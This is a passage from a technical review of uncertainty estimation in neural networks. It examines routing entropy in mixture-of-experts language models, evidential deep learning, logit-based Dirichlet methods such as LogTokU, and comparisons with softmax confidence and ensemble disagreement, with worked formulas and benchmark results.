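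For those tests, they applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to the images. They divided each image into patches and used thresholds to classify each patch as accurate or inaccurate and as certain or uncertain. One score is the share of patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain, which they summarised as the area under its curve across thresholds. With mutual information, the mixture of experts scored 93.2%, compared with 78.0% for an ensemble that averaged the same two experts.

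This score is a poor guide to how well a method finds errors. A single network with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network to produce varied predictions, scored 84.8% with mutual information, but it did not mark more than 14.4% of the inaccurate patches as uncertain at any threshold. An accurate model can score well by marking nearly every patch as certain. The ranking of methods also depends on the uncertainty measure. With the entropy of the combined prediction, the mixture scored 79.0%, slightly below the ensemble's 79.5%.

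Pavlitska and colleagues found that the ensemble often had lower calibration error than the mixture on the corrupted images, but the mixture's uncertainty corresponded better with which patches were wrong.

### Why routing entropy can miss errors

The way a language model trains its router gives further reasons to expect weak results. Yoon and colleagues write out how the loss C on the next token changes with the router's score sⱼ for expert j. If the router selected that expert, the derivative is

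∂C/∂sⱼ = gⱼ × ∇C · (Eⱼ(x) − h)

Here gⱼ is the expert's weight, Eⱼ(x) is its output, h is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs, and ∇C is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. If the router did not select the expert, the derivative is zero.

When the selected experts produce nearly the same output for a token, Eⱼ(x) − h is close to zero for all of them. The loss on that token then barely depends on how the router weights them, so the weights depend on other things, such as the router's initial parameters and its training on other tokens. Routing entropy can therefore stay high on a token that the model handles well.

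Load balancing also affects the weights. Designers often add a loss term that encourages the router to use all experts about equally, since otherwise a few could handle most of the computation. As Yoon and colleagues point out, this term depends on statistics across many tokens. With two experts, a router could satisfy it by giving every token weights of 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. It could also give half of the tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half the reverse, with an entropy of 0.33 nats. Both balance the load perfectly, and the entropy does not indicate which tokens are wrong in either case.

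A router can also be confident in a bad choice. The derivative for an unselected expert is zero, so training on a token never compares the selected experts with the ones that didn't run. If a better combination exists, that token gives the router no direct signal about it, and the router may become more confident in the combination it already uses.

Yoon and colleagues' experiment, which replaced the router's selections in Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 alternatives, suggests that this matters most on difficult tokens. On easy tokens, where the alternatives gave the actual next token an average probability above 90%, the router's selection was the best of the 33 in 51.9% of cases. On difficult tokens, where that average was 50% or less, it was the best in only 0.8% of cases, compared with the 3% expected from picking one of the 33 at random.

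That last comparison makes the router look worse than it is. The researchers created the alternatives by adding random noise to the router's scores, which probably made their results more spread out than the router's own. A selection near the middle of such a group will seldom be the best or the worst. On the same difficult tokens, the router's selection was among the best ten 36.7% of the time, a little above the 30% expected by chance. The router's preferences on these tokens are better described as nearly uninformative than as wrong.

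The pattern also appeared in the first and middle layers of Qwen3 and in three other models, although it was weaker in OLMoE, where the router's selection was the best on 6.4% of difficult tokens. Some of the missed improvement seems achievable. When Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router to prefer the better alternatives, the models' success rates on competition mathematics problems changed.

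These results don't settle whether routing entropy detects difficult tokens. It would be a good warning if the router spread its weights widely on exactly the tokens where it had no useful basis for choosing. But the training loss doesn't encourage this, and Fonseca and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't happen reliably.

Entropy may also be high on tokens that rarely cause factual errors. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts*, report that punctuation and function words, such as "the" and "of", have high routing entropy in their models. A system that deferred the tokens with the highest entropy could therefore use up much of its deferral budget on harmless ones.

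This finding has another possible interpretation. A language model processes each token to predict the next, so the routing entropy at "the" belongs to the computation that predicts the following noun, which may be hard to predict and which the model may well get wrong. Any test of routing entropy has to specify whether it compares the entropy with the token the network is processing or the one it is predicting.

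The design of Shihab and colleagues' router also shows how much the level of entropy can depend on a setting. Each expert has a subspace, which is a set of directions in the space of token vectors, and a learned concentration κₑ. The expert's weight is proportional to

exp(α κₑ ‖Pₑx‖²)

where Pₑx is the part of the token's vector that lies in the expert's subspace. The models train with α = 1, but a user can change α afterwards to make routing more or less selective. At α = 0, all experts have equal weights, so with eight experts every token has an entropy of 2.08 nats. As α grows, the entropy approaches zero for any token with a single highest-scoring expert. A threshold for suspicious tokens would have to change with α.

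Shihab and colleagues call the result a posterior, and one version uses a small extra network to adjust the concentrations for each token. But this posterior is over which expert should handle the token, so it is a single set of weights and has no equivalent to the spread of a Dirichlet over many possible sets.

### Aleatoric or epistemic

Researchers disagree about what kind of uncertainty routing entropy represents. Fonseca and colleagues treat it as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, arguing that a router may be uncertain about tokens in areas where the model lacks sufficient knowledge. Li and Wicker also describe the uncertainty in their routers as epistemic, but Chen and colleagues, in an ACL 2026 paper, treat routing entropy as aleatoric.

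The case for calling routing uncertainty epistemic relies on an analogy with ensembles. If several plausible versions of a model predict different next tokens, the uncertainty probably reflects a lack of knowledge, and experts might serve as those versions. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with a single set of trained parameters has no posterior over them, so they describe routing signals as empirical stand-ins for disagreement between versions. Their main support is the work of Pavlitska and colleagues on images. But the positive results there came from comparing the experts' predictions, while the gate's entropy barely changed on unfamiliar scenes. The analogy therefore supports measuring expert disagreement more than it supports measuring routing entropy.

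The standard formulas give some support to the aleatoric label. An ordinary router produces a single set of weights for each token, with no distribution over those weights, so the mutual information is zero and all the entropy falls into the expected-entropy term, which researchers usually call aleatoric. However, that name suits probabilities of outcomes that vary in the data, such as the next word. The choice of expert isn't an outcome in the data, so similar weights on two experts don't mean that the text is ambiguous.

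One could test whether routing entropy reflects epistemic uncertainty by training a model on more text from an unfamiliar subject and checking whether its routing entropy on that subject falls. The result would be hard to interpret, because load balancing or interchangeable experts could keep the entropy high after the model had learned the subject. For finding errors, whether the entropy reflects ambiguity or ignorance matters less than how well it ranks wrong tokens above correct ones, since both can lead to wrong tokens.

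### Routers trained to predict loss

The best evidence that a router can carry information about a token's difficulty comes from cross-entropy guided routing, a September 2026 method that trains routers to predict the loss on each token. The predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 with the actual loss and a Spearman correlation of 0.56, which compares only the rankings. Both figures are for averages over groups of tokens.

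Averaging can make a weak signal look much stronger. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.10 with the loss on individual tokens, and the tokens form groups of 25 that share the same score. If the remaining variation in the loss is independent between tokens, averaging within each group divides its variance by 25, and the correlation between the group averages rises to 0.45. Scores with the reported correlations could therefore help identify difficult passages or types of token but be of little use for any one token.

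Loss also differs from error, so even a router that predicted loss perfectly would flag some harmless tokens and miss false statements that the reference text repeats.

Still, the result is evidence that routers can provide information about errors. A router receives the token's hidden vector, which may contain considerable information about how hard the next prediction is, but ordinary training doesn't require the router's weights to reflect it. InnerExpert also used a training target that ordinary routers lack, labels for false tokens, and its AUROC was far higher than that of raw routing entropy. A Dirichlet router trained only on the next-token loss and a KL penalty has neither target.

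## Dirichlet distributions over the output instead of the routing

Placing the Dirichlet over a network's possible answers is older and better tested than placing it over the routing. The Dirichlet's mean gives the class or token probabilities, and α₀ should indicate how much evidence supports them. The training data include the correct answers, which a router lacks, but the usual training losses don't make α₀ measure evidence. Most of the method's successes are in detecting unfamiliar inputs.

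### Prior networks and evidential deep learning

Two groups proposed the idea independently in 2018. One group, Malinin and Gales, trained "prior networks" to output sharp Dirichlets for familiar images and flat ones for images labelled as unfamiliar. With three classes, the targets might be Dir(101, 1, 1) and Dir(1, 1, 1), and the training loss is the KL divergence between the target and the network's output.

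Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced, does without the unfamiliar images. Like Huang's later networks, it outputs evidence eₖ for each class and sets αₖ = eₖ + 1. Its measure of ignorance is vacuity:

u = K/α₀

Vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. Evidence of (7, 1, 1) gives Dir(8, 2, 2) and a vacuity of 0.25, while ten times as much evidence gives Dir(71, 11, 11) and a vacuity of 0.03.

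Implementations differ in how they turn a network's raw outputs into evidence. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) replaces negative outputs with zero and keeps positive ones, whereas Hofman and colleagues take the exponential of each output. If every raw output is zero, the first rule gives a vacuity of 1 and the second gives 0.5, so vacuities from different implementations aren't directly comparable.

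The original loss is the squared error between the correct answer and a vector of class probabilities w drawn from the Dirichlet, averaged over draws. If yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and mₖ is the average probability of class k, this equals

Σₖ (mₖ − yₖ)² + Σₖ mₖ(1 − mₖ)/(α₀ + 1)

The second term shrinks as α₀ grows. When the first class is correct, Dir(8, 2, 2) has a loss of 0.205 and Dir(80, 20, 20) has a loss of 0.171, although both give the same class probabilities. This part of the loss therefore always favours more evidence. A regulariser counteracts this by adding λ times the KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet. Training usually raises λ gradually, so that the network can learn the classes before the penalty takes full effect. Hofman and colleagues use a final λ of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and this difference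 greatly affects what α₀ means.

### The case against treating α₀ as evidence

The main objection concerns what the spread of the Dirichlet should represent. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing it with how much the probabilities for a single input would vary across many ordinary classifiers, each trained on a separately drawn training set of the same size. If those probabilities vary widely, one training set isn't enough to settle the answer, and the Dirichlet for that input should be wide. With larger training sets, the classifiers should agree more closely and the Dirichlet should narrow.

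The next premise is that labels alone don't lead a network to match this reference. Some methods compute the loss from the averaged class probabilities, so it ignores the total concentration, as the task loss does in Ferrari's code listing. When Jürgens and colleagues trained such a network 40 times on the same data, the parameters varied widely between runs.

Other methods compute the loss for each draw and then average it. Common losses are convex, so the average loss over draws can't be lower than the loss at the average prediction, and the two are equal when every draw is the same. With the log loss, the average is ψ(α₀) − ψ(αᵧ), where α₀ is the total concentration and αᵧ is the correct class's parameter. It is 0.427 for Dir(8, 2, 2) and 0.408 for Dir(80, 20, 20), and it approaches 0.405 as α₀ grows with the proportions fixed. A point mass, which has no spread, therefore minimises this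 loss, however small the training set. In Jürgens and colleagues' simulation, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

A regulariser stops this growth, but it then determines the scale of α₀ itself. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out where training ends up. Let ηₖ(x) be the true probability of class k for input x, and let Dir(β) be the prior. With the log loss, the average over possible labels is

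E_q[−Σₖ ηₖ(x) log wₖ] + λ KL(q ‖ Dir(β))

Multiplying the density of Dir(β) by each wₖ raised to the power ηₖ(x)/λ gives, up to a constant, the density of another Dirichlet. The whole expression can therefore be rewritten as

λ KL(q ‖ Dir(β + η(x)/λ)) + constant

The best output is therefore Dir(β + η(x)/λ).

Because the true class probabilities sum to 1, a flat prior gives every input the same total concentration, α₀ = K + 1/λ, regardless of how many similar examples were in the training data. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, every input has an α₀ of 110 and a vacuity of 0.09. Raising λ to 0.1 changes these to 20 and 0.5. Since neither value varies between inputs, neither can be used to identify inputs with few similar training examples.

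The problem is that the training loss averages observations, while Bayes' rule adds them up. If nine spins of the spinner from the background section give red seven times and the other colours once each, the loss with λ = 1/9 and Bayes' rule both give Dir(8, 2, 2). Ninety spins in the same ratio have the same average, so the loss gives Dir(8, 2, 2) again, whereas Bayes' rule gives Dir(71, 11, 11).

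Differential entropy can still vary between inputs at this optimum, but only because their true class probabilities differ. With three classes and λ = 0.1, an input with only one possible label gets Dir(11, 1, 1), which has a differential entropy of −3.14. An input whose three labels are equally likely gets Dir(4.33, 4.33, 4.33), which has a differential entropy of −1.52. The second input's entropy is higher because its label is ambiguous, even if the network has seen a million examples of both inputs.

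The formula is exact for the log loss. With the squared error of the original evidential method and a flat prior, the ideal density is proportional to exp(−‖w − η(x)‖²/λ), which peaks at the true probabilities η(x) and has a width that depends on λ. The total concentration of the closest Dirichlet may vary between inputs, but only because η(x) varies, so the amount of data still has no effect.

All of this assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the optimum, but Shen and colleagues found similar behaviour in practice. As they trained networks on more data, accuracy rose while the average mutual information on test images stayed almost constant. The networks' estimates of aleatoric uncertainty also changed with λ, even though the label noise stayed the same. In their simulation, Jürgens and colleagues tried several values of λ between 0 and 0.5, and none brought the network's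 output close to the reference distribution.

Even if α₀ measured evidence, the Dirichlet's fixed covariance pattern would still be a limitation here, as it is in a router. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out that two inputs can have the same average prediction but different patterns of disagreement between versions of a model, and that a Dirichlet with a given total concentration can't express the difference.

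### Why the method can still be useful

The formula for the optimum applies only to inputs that the training data cover. On other inputs, the loss doesn't directly constrain the output, so α₀ depends on how the network extrapolates. If evidence tends to fall as inputs become less like the training data, α₀ can detect unfamiliar inputs even though it isn't a count of anything. Prior networks are trained directly to produce less evidence on unfamiliar inputs.

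Shen and colleagues therefore view these methods as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. They show that the training objective closely matches that of an existing detector, which raises the sum of a classifier's exponentiated logits on familiar data and lowers it on unfamiliar data. On CIFAR-10, reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 improved detection. At the smaller value, the ideal α₀ is 10,010, which is implausibly large as an amount of evidence but helps distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

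Defenders of the method don't necessarily dispute the mathematics. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes high uncertainty away from the training data as an intentional design choice. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) use a related method to predict which search results people will click. They prove that a point mass would maximise their training objective, then cite Meinert and colleagues' argument that evidential learning is a useful heuristic rather than an exact measure. Jürgens and colleagues also accept that many applications need only a ranking of inputs, which may explain the good results.

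Some evidence supports this reply. Bala, Ganatra and Sethi (2026) add an evidential network to an already trained classifier in *Weight Entropy-Maximised Evidential Metamodel for Post Hoc Uncertainty*. They report better AUROC and calibration than the original classifier on seven image benchmarks, several of them medical. But the added network also receives features from several of the classifier's layers, so the Dirichlet may not account for all of the improvement.

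The reply mostly supports using the class probabilities to find mistakes. When Shen and colleagues tested several methods for identifying misclassified images, they scored the images by total uncertainty, since either noise or ignorance can cause a mistake. The best results came from training several classifiers with different initial parameters or training data, then training one network to output a Dirichlet that matches the spread of their predictions. The spread then depends on the amount of data, because classifiers trained on more data should disagree less. But training all those classifiers first requires much of the computation that a single Dirichlet network was meant to avoid.

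### Epistemic calibration and possibility theory

Hoarau's epistemic calibration, which the section on tracking errors introduced, looks like a way to test whether a model's reported spread is right. For each group of inputs that receive the same distribution, Hoarau compares the variance of that distribution with the average squared gap between its draws and the observed frequency f of the positive class. But this average gap can be expanded as

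variance + (f − m)²

where m is the distribution's mean. The variance cancels in the comparison, so the test checks only whether m matches f. Multiplying all the concentration parameters by ten would leave the result unchanged.

An evidential network could therefore pass the test even if λ had set its α₀. At Shen and colleagues' optimum for two classes, the mean differs from the true probability by at most 1/(2 + 1/λ), or less than 0.01 when λ = 0.01. Hoarau found clear differences in epistemic calibration among ensembles and Bayesian methods on two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, but didn't test evidential networks.

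*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) tries to give the Dirichlet a sounder basis. It replaces probability with possibility theory, in which each hypothesis has a plausibility between 0 and 1 and the most plausible one has a value of 1. Plausibilities don't have to sum to 1, so giving every hypothesis a plausibility of 1 can represent complete ignorance. A prediction for a given input is as plausible as the best-fitting network that would make it. The paper's method, DAPPr, trains a network to approximate these plausibilities with a function shaped like a Dirichlet, and measures epistemic uncertainty as K/α₀.

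When Ni and colleagues trained on more of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, DAPPr's uncertainty fell steadily, while that of a standard evidential network sometimes rose. DAPPr's behaviour meets the objection, but its derivation doesn't fully explain it. To make the calculation tractable, Ni and colleagues assume that a large network can change its prediction on one training example without affecting the others. The target for an example then depends only on its own label, so an image with a thousand close neighbours has the same target as an isolated image with the same label. The loss also keeps rewarding a larger parameter for the correct class, and the regulariser penalises only the other classes' parameters. Some of the fall in uncertainty might therefore come from the extra training steps that usually come with a larger dataset.

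DAPPr's results on unfamiliar questions are strong. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on the science questions in OpenBookQA and tested whether its uncertainty could distinguish those questions from others.

| Method | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.604 | 0.533 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.773 | 0.742 |
| DAPPr | 0.904 | 0.951 |

The figures are AUROCs. On the same datasets, Li and Wicker's router variance reached only 0.709 and 0.609. The models and training methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but a distribution over the answers seems to have worked much better for this task than one over routing. The task still tests whether inputs are familiar. To detect mistakes on images, Ni and colleagues used the largest average class probability instead of K/α₀.

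### Reading a language model's logits as evidence

All the methods so far require special training. LogTokU, introduced in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025), gets a Dirichlet for each token from an ordinary language model. It is meant to separate ambiguity from ignorance, which next-token probabilities can't do. For example, when LLaMA-2 was asked to name a US president, it gave its most likely first name a probability of only 0.377, because the probability was split among several right answers. Ma and colleagues argue that logits can distinguish the two cases, because a model trained on many relevant examples should have high logits for several tokens.

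LogTokU uses a token's K largest logits directly as the concentration parameters of a Dirichlet. Ma and colleagues measure aleatoric uncertainty by the expected entropy of this Dirichlet, and epistemic uncertainty by K/Σ(αₖ + 1), a slight variation on vacuity. A token's reliability score is 1 divided by the product of the two. The score doesn't use differential entropy, and a token gets a low score only if both uncertainties are fairly high.

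In Ma and colleagues' example, one token has top logits of 20 and 18, and another has 30 and 28.

| | Logits 20 and 18 | Logits 30 and 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| Average probabilities under the Dirichlet | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
| Expected entropy (nats) | 0.679 | 0.684 |
| Vacuity-like term | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Reliability | 29 | 44 |

Softmax gives the same probabilities for both tokens, but LogTokU's reliability score is about 50% higher for the second. The table also shows that the Dirichlet's expected entropy is close to the maximum of 0.693 in both cases, which indicates a near tie, even though the model gives the first option a much higher probability. Softmax depends on the difference between logits, while the Dirichlet's mean depends on their ratio, so the Dirichlet isn't centered on the probabilities that the model uses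 to generate text.

### Whether training fixes the scale of the logits

LogTokU works as intended only if the overall size of the logits reflects what the model has learned. The training loss doesn't directly constrain that size, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that training constrains the size anyway. They rewrite the usual loss as an evidential loss plus a remainder, which they describe as a penalty on the size of the logits.

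The numbers from their example show why this doesn't work. Suppose the first token is correct. With logits of 20 and 18, the evidential part is 0.644 and the remainder is −0.517. With logits of 30 and 28, they are 0.660 and −0.533. Both pairs add up to 0.127. The rewriting adds a term and subtracts it again, so the two parts' effects on the scale cancel exactly.

The gradients lead to the same conclusion. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit j is pⱼ − yⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability of token j and yⱼ is 1 if token j is correct and 0 otherwise. These derivatives sum to zero, so the loss has no gradient in the direction that raises or lowers all the logits by the same amount.

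One can even change LogTokU's ranking without changing the model's behaviour. The final layer computes each logit by multiplying the hidden vector h by a row of learned weights. Adding the same vector v to every row adds v·h to every logit, which leaves the output probabilities unchanged. However, v·h differs between positions in the text. Suppose it is 15 at the token with logits of 20 and 18, and 0 at the other. The first token now has logits of 35 and 33, a vacuity-like term of 0.029, and a higher reliability than the second.

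Training settles on one of these equivalent models, so Ma and colleagues are right that the logits end up with a definite scale. But which one it settles on depends on factors such as the initial weights, the optimiser and any penalty on large weights, none of which measures how often the model has seen similar text. The scale might still correlate with familiarity, because it depends on the hidden vector, but that has to be tested, and the result could differ between models.

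### Tests of LogTokU

Ma and colleagues tested LogTokU on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored each answer by averaging the reliability of its least reliable tokens. LogTokU's AUROC was 0.02 to 0.08 higher than that of next-token entropy for all six Llama models. For example, it was 0.718 compared with 0.643 for LLaMA2-7B, and 0.697 compared with 0.640 for LLaMA3-70B.

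An answer counted as correct if it scored above 0.5 against a reference on BLEURT, a trained measure of text similarity. Similarity scores can favour some uncertainty methods through features such as length, as Santilli and colleagues found with other measures. Semantic entropy scored only between 0.49 and 0.54 on the three Llama 2 models. The labels could be the cause, but the benchmark might be too, since a model that has learned a misconception may repeat it consistently.

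A second experiment is more informative about the scale of the logits because it uses only the vacuity-like term. The models labelled the emotion in a tweet and could add a second label, gaining credit if it was right and losing credit if it was wrong. With LLaMA2-13B, a rule that added a label when the term was low scored 86.2%, compared with 74.9% for a rule based on entropy. With LLaMA3-3B, the gap was much smaller, 83.9% to 82.3%. The scale of the logits therefore seems to contain some useful information in these models, even though the theoretical argument for it fails.

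In *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) retested LogTokU on two models and three sets of questions. A language model judged the answers for two of the sets, BioASQ (biomedicine) and TriviaQA (general knowledge).

| Model | Questions | Entropy | LogTokU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | TruthfulQA | 0.673 | 0.722 |
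| LLaMA2-70B | BioASQ | 0.597 | 0.590 |
| LLaMA2-70B | TriviaQA | 0.593 | 0.644 |
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | 0.659 | 0.660 |
| Qwen3-32B | BioASQ | 0.647 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-32B | TriviaQA | 0.666 | 0.752 |

LogTokU was clearly ahead of entropy in three of the six comparisons and level with it in the others. Most of these figures have a reported margin of error of three to five points, so some of the clearer gains are uncertain. On Qwen3-32B, the newer model, the advantage on TruthfulQA disappeared. The retest isn't independent, because two of LogTokU's four designers took part in it.

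Results for individual tokens suggest that labelled examples may help more than a new formula. *UT-ACA* (2026) used a second language model to label tokens from Llama-3.1-8B as correct, hallucinated or unknown. Simple scores based on the spread of the top logits, or on the gap between the top two, detected uncertain tokens poorly. An evidential classifier trained on the labels and the model's hidden vectors detected 74% of the uncertain tokens, with a mean accuracy of 71%. These figures are based on the average probability that its Dirichlet gave to the "uncertain" class, so they aren't evidence for using the Dirichlet's spread. The two simple scores don't change when all the logits shift by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't test what is new in LogTokU.

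Cui and colleagues mainly wanted to extend LogTokU to models such as GPT-4, whose logits users can't fully access. They trained a small proxy, LLaMA3-3B, to imitate the larger model's answers while training a second network to tell the imitations from the originals. The training set contained only 1,000 answers to 100 prompts. To assess an answer from GPT-4, they ran its text through the proxy and applied the LogTokU formulas to the proxy's logits. On TruthfulQA, this gave an AUROC of 0.808.

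The small model did nearly as well without any of this training, with an AUROC of 0.778. Half of the prompts for the imitation training came from the evaluation tasks, which may account for some of the remaining difference. For answers from LLaMA2-70B, the untrained proxy scored 0.780, compared with 0.722 for LogTokU using LLaMA2-70B's own logits. The proxy's logits can't measure the evidence that the larger model accumulated in training. They may instead reflect how plausible or unusual an answer is under another language model, which would make the proxy a second check on the text that takes little compute.

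## Comparison with softmax confidence and ensemble disagreement

Any new uncertainty signal should be compared with two older ones, the probabilities a network already outputs and the disagreement between several versions of the network. In most direct comparisons, the output probabilities identify errors at least as well as disagreement does, and they require far less compute. Disagreement is better at detecting corrupted inputs and, less consistently, unfamiliar ones. Neither signal detects a falsehood that every version of the network has learned.

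### What the signals measure and cost

Softmax confidence and output entropy come from a single pass through the network. In 2017, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the largest softmax probability as a baseline for detecting both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs, and researchers still compare new methods with it. *REWIND* (2026) uses output entropy instead, averaging it over the tokens in each response to a reasoning problem. The average was 0.371 for wrong responses and 0.177 for correct ones, and its AUROC for detecting wrong responses was 0.746.

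Output entropy takes about as little compute as a router's entropy, and it detected false tokens better in both models that Fonseca and colleagues tested.

Output entropy, however, like any measure based on a single list of probabilities, doesn't show why the model is uncertain. Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026), in *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to turn plain-language requests into commands for a network switch. Entropy on the values in a command correlated with missing details in the request, and entropy on its keywords correlated with vague descriptions of the task. If a request to create a user account omits the name, for example, more training on switches wouldn't enable the model to supply it.

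In principle, comparing several models can separate ambiguity from ignorance. Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017, consist of copies of a network trained from different random starting weights. The formula for their mutual information is the same as for a Dirichlet, with ensemble members in place of random draws. Malinin and Gales extended the approach to generated text in 2021.

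Training a large language model several times is rarely practical, so researchers use cheaper substitutes:

- Dropout sampling compares several passes through one network, each with different parts disabled. Many language models never used dropout in training, which weakens the theoretical case for this method.
- A Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, making it wider in directions where the loss is flatter. Liang and colleagues note that the parameters of language models are too numerous for a full distribution over them, so most methods cover only a small part of the network.
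- A LoRA ensemble freezes the main weights and trains a small adapter for each member. The adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two much thinner matrices. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) uses such adapters to compute mutual information at every token.

In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) measured the computational requirements of eight-member ensembles of BERT, a small language model. Their own method splits each weight matrix into directions and strengths, shares the directions across members, and trains separate strengths for each.

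| Method | Extra parameters | Computation per input (billion operations) | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | – | 21.9 | 3.1 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 700% | 175.2 | 24.8 ms |
| LoRA ensemble | 10.3% | 175.2 | 21.9 ms |
| Singular value ensemble | 1.0% | 175.2 | 21.9 ms |
| Laplace approximation over LoRA | 4.0% | 68.2 | 313 ms |

Sharing weights saves nearly all of the extra storage but none of the computation, since every member still needs its own pass.

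Some Bayesian language models have not yet been tested for whether their uncertainty tracks errors. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies a Laplace approximation to one layer of each expert, a natural alternative to a distribution over routing, but evaluates only accuracy, calibration and average loss. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (Ruffenach, 2026) builds random sampling into the feed-forward layers and reports a next-token mutual information of about 0.12, compared with an average loss of 4.8, but does not check whether mutual information is higher on wrong predictions.

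### Three members and a two-way choice

Suppose three models each choose between two possible tokens. In an undecided ensemble, all three give probabilities of (0.5, 0.5). In a divided ensemble, two give (0.9, 0.1) and one gives (0.1, 0.9). Entropies are in nats.

| | Undecided | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.63, 0.37) |
| Total entropy (of the average prediction) | 0.693 | 0.657 |
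| Expected entropy (average over members) | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.332 |

Total entropy is almost the same for both ensembles, but mutual information distinguishes them because about half of the divided ensemble's total entropy comes from disagreement. Running only one member of the divided ensemble would show a confidence of 0.9 and no sign of that disagreement.

When three models all output 0.5, their mutual information is zero whether the input is ambiguous or none of them has learned anything relevant to the question. The usual interpretation, that the undecided ensemble reflects an ambiguous input and the divided ensemble reflects a lack of knowledge, can therefore be wrong. In general, expected entropy equals the noise in the data exactly only if each member is perfectly calibrated (*Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, 2026).

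### Fitting a Dirichlet to an ensemble

A Dirichlet can summarise the members' predictions. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, choose the parameters so that the Dirichlet's means and variances match those of the ensemble. With two options, if m is the average probability of the first option and v is its variance across members, the total concentration is

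α₀ = m(1 − m)/v − 1

For the divided ensemble, the mean m is 0.633 and the variance v is 0.142, which gives Dir(0.40, 0.23). Its mutual information is 0.37, a little above the 0.33 computed from the members. For the undecided ensemble, v is zero and the Dirichlet collapses to a point at (0.5, 0.5).

The fit preserves the average and the amount of disagreement but changes the shape of the distribution. Both parameters are below 1, so the density is highest near probabilities of 0 and 1, although no member gave a prediction that extreme. Three members are also too few to estimate a variance reliably. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by two instead of three, as statisticians often do for small samples, lowers α₀ from 0.63 to 0.09.

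Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki report that rejecting the inputs with the highest Dirichlet variance works at least as well as evidential networks, but their method has to run the whole ensemble. Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, avoid this by training a single student model to output a Dirichlet that fits a teacher's predictions. One teacher was Mistral-7B with several prompts, and the other sampled its adapter weights from a Laplace approximation. On four text-classification datasets, the student was 11 to 36 times as fast as the prompt ensemble, and the largest speed-up cut the time from 9,852 seconds to 268. They report that the students' accuracy and uncertainty estimates were comparable to their teachers'.

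A student with an ordinary softmax output would be just as fast, but it would learn only the average prediction. The Dirichlet student can also learn how much the teacher's predictions vary, but only to a limited extent because, like an evidential network, it can't output a parameter below 1. This rules out Dir(0.40, 0.23). For the divided ensemble, its training loss (without regularisation) is lowest when the second parameter is 1 and the first is 1/0.838, where 0.838 is the members' average value of −log p for the first option. The result is Dir(1.19, 1), which has an average prediction of (0.54, 0.46) and a mutual information of only 0.18.

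A two-option Dirichlet with parameters of at least 1 has a mutual information of at most 0.19, the value for a flat distribution. The student can therefore reproduce mild disagreement but always understates a sharp conflict. In this example, it also understates the majority's preference.

### Finding errors

The November 2026 *probly* benchmark by Hofman and colleagues covers 23 methods. For selective prediction, each method rejects the images with the highest total uncertainty. The score is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over all rejection rates.

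| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.997 |
| One model | 0.927 | 0.993 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.921 | 0.990 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.993 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.987 |

The deep ensemble did best on ImageNet, but it led a single model by only 0.8 percentage points. Some or all of that lead could come from fewer mistakes, since the score depends on accuracy as well as ranking. The evidential network did worse than the ordinary one on both datasets.

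The benchmark uses total uncertainty for this task, so it doesn't test whether disagreement alone would find errors better. Turkoglu and colleagues test this by ranking the same ensemble's predictions by softmax confidence and by mutual information, which measures disagreement. Their four-member deep ensemble, trained on CIFAR-100, had an error rate of 14.9%. Rejecting the 20% of images with the lowest confidence cut the error rate to 5.8%, while rejecting the 20% with the highest mutual information cut it to 7.6%. The area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.028 for confidence and 0.034 for mutual information. Their singular value ensemble gave nearly identical results. These figures come from a single training run, but the gap was consistent across all the rejection rates they report.

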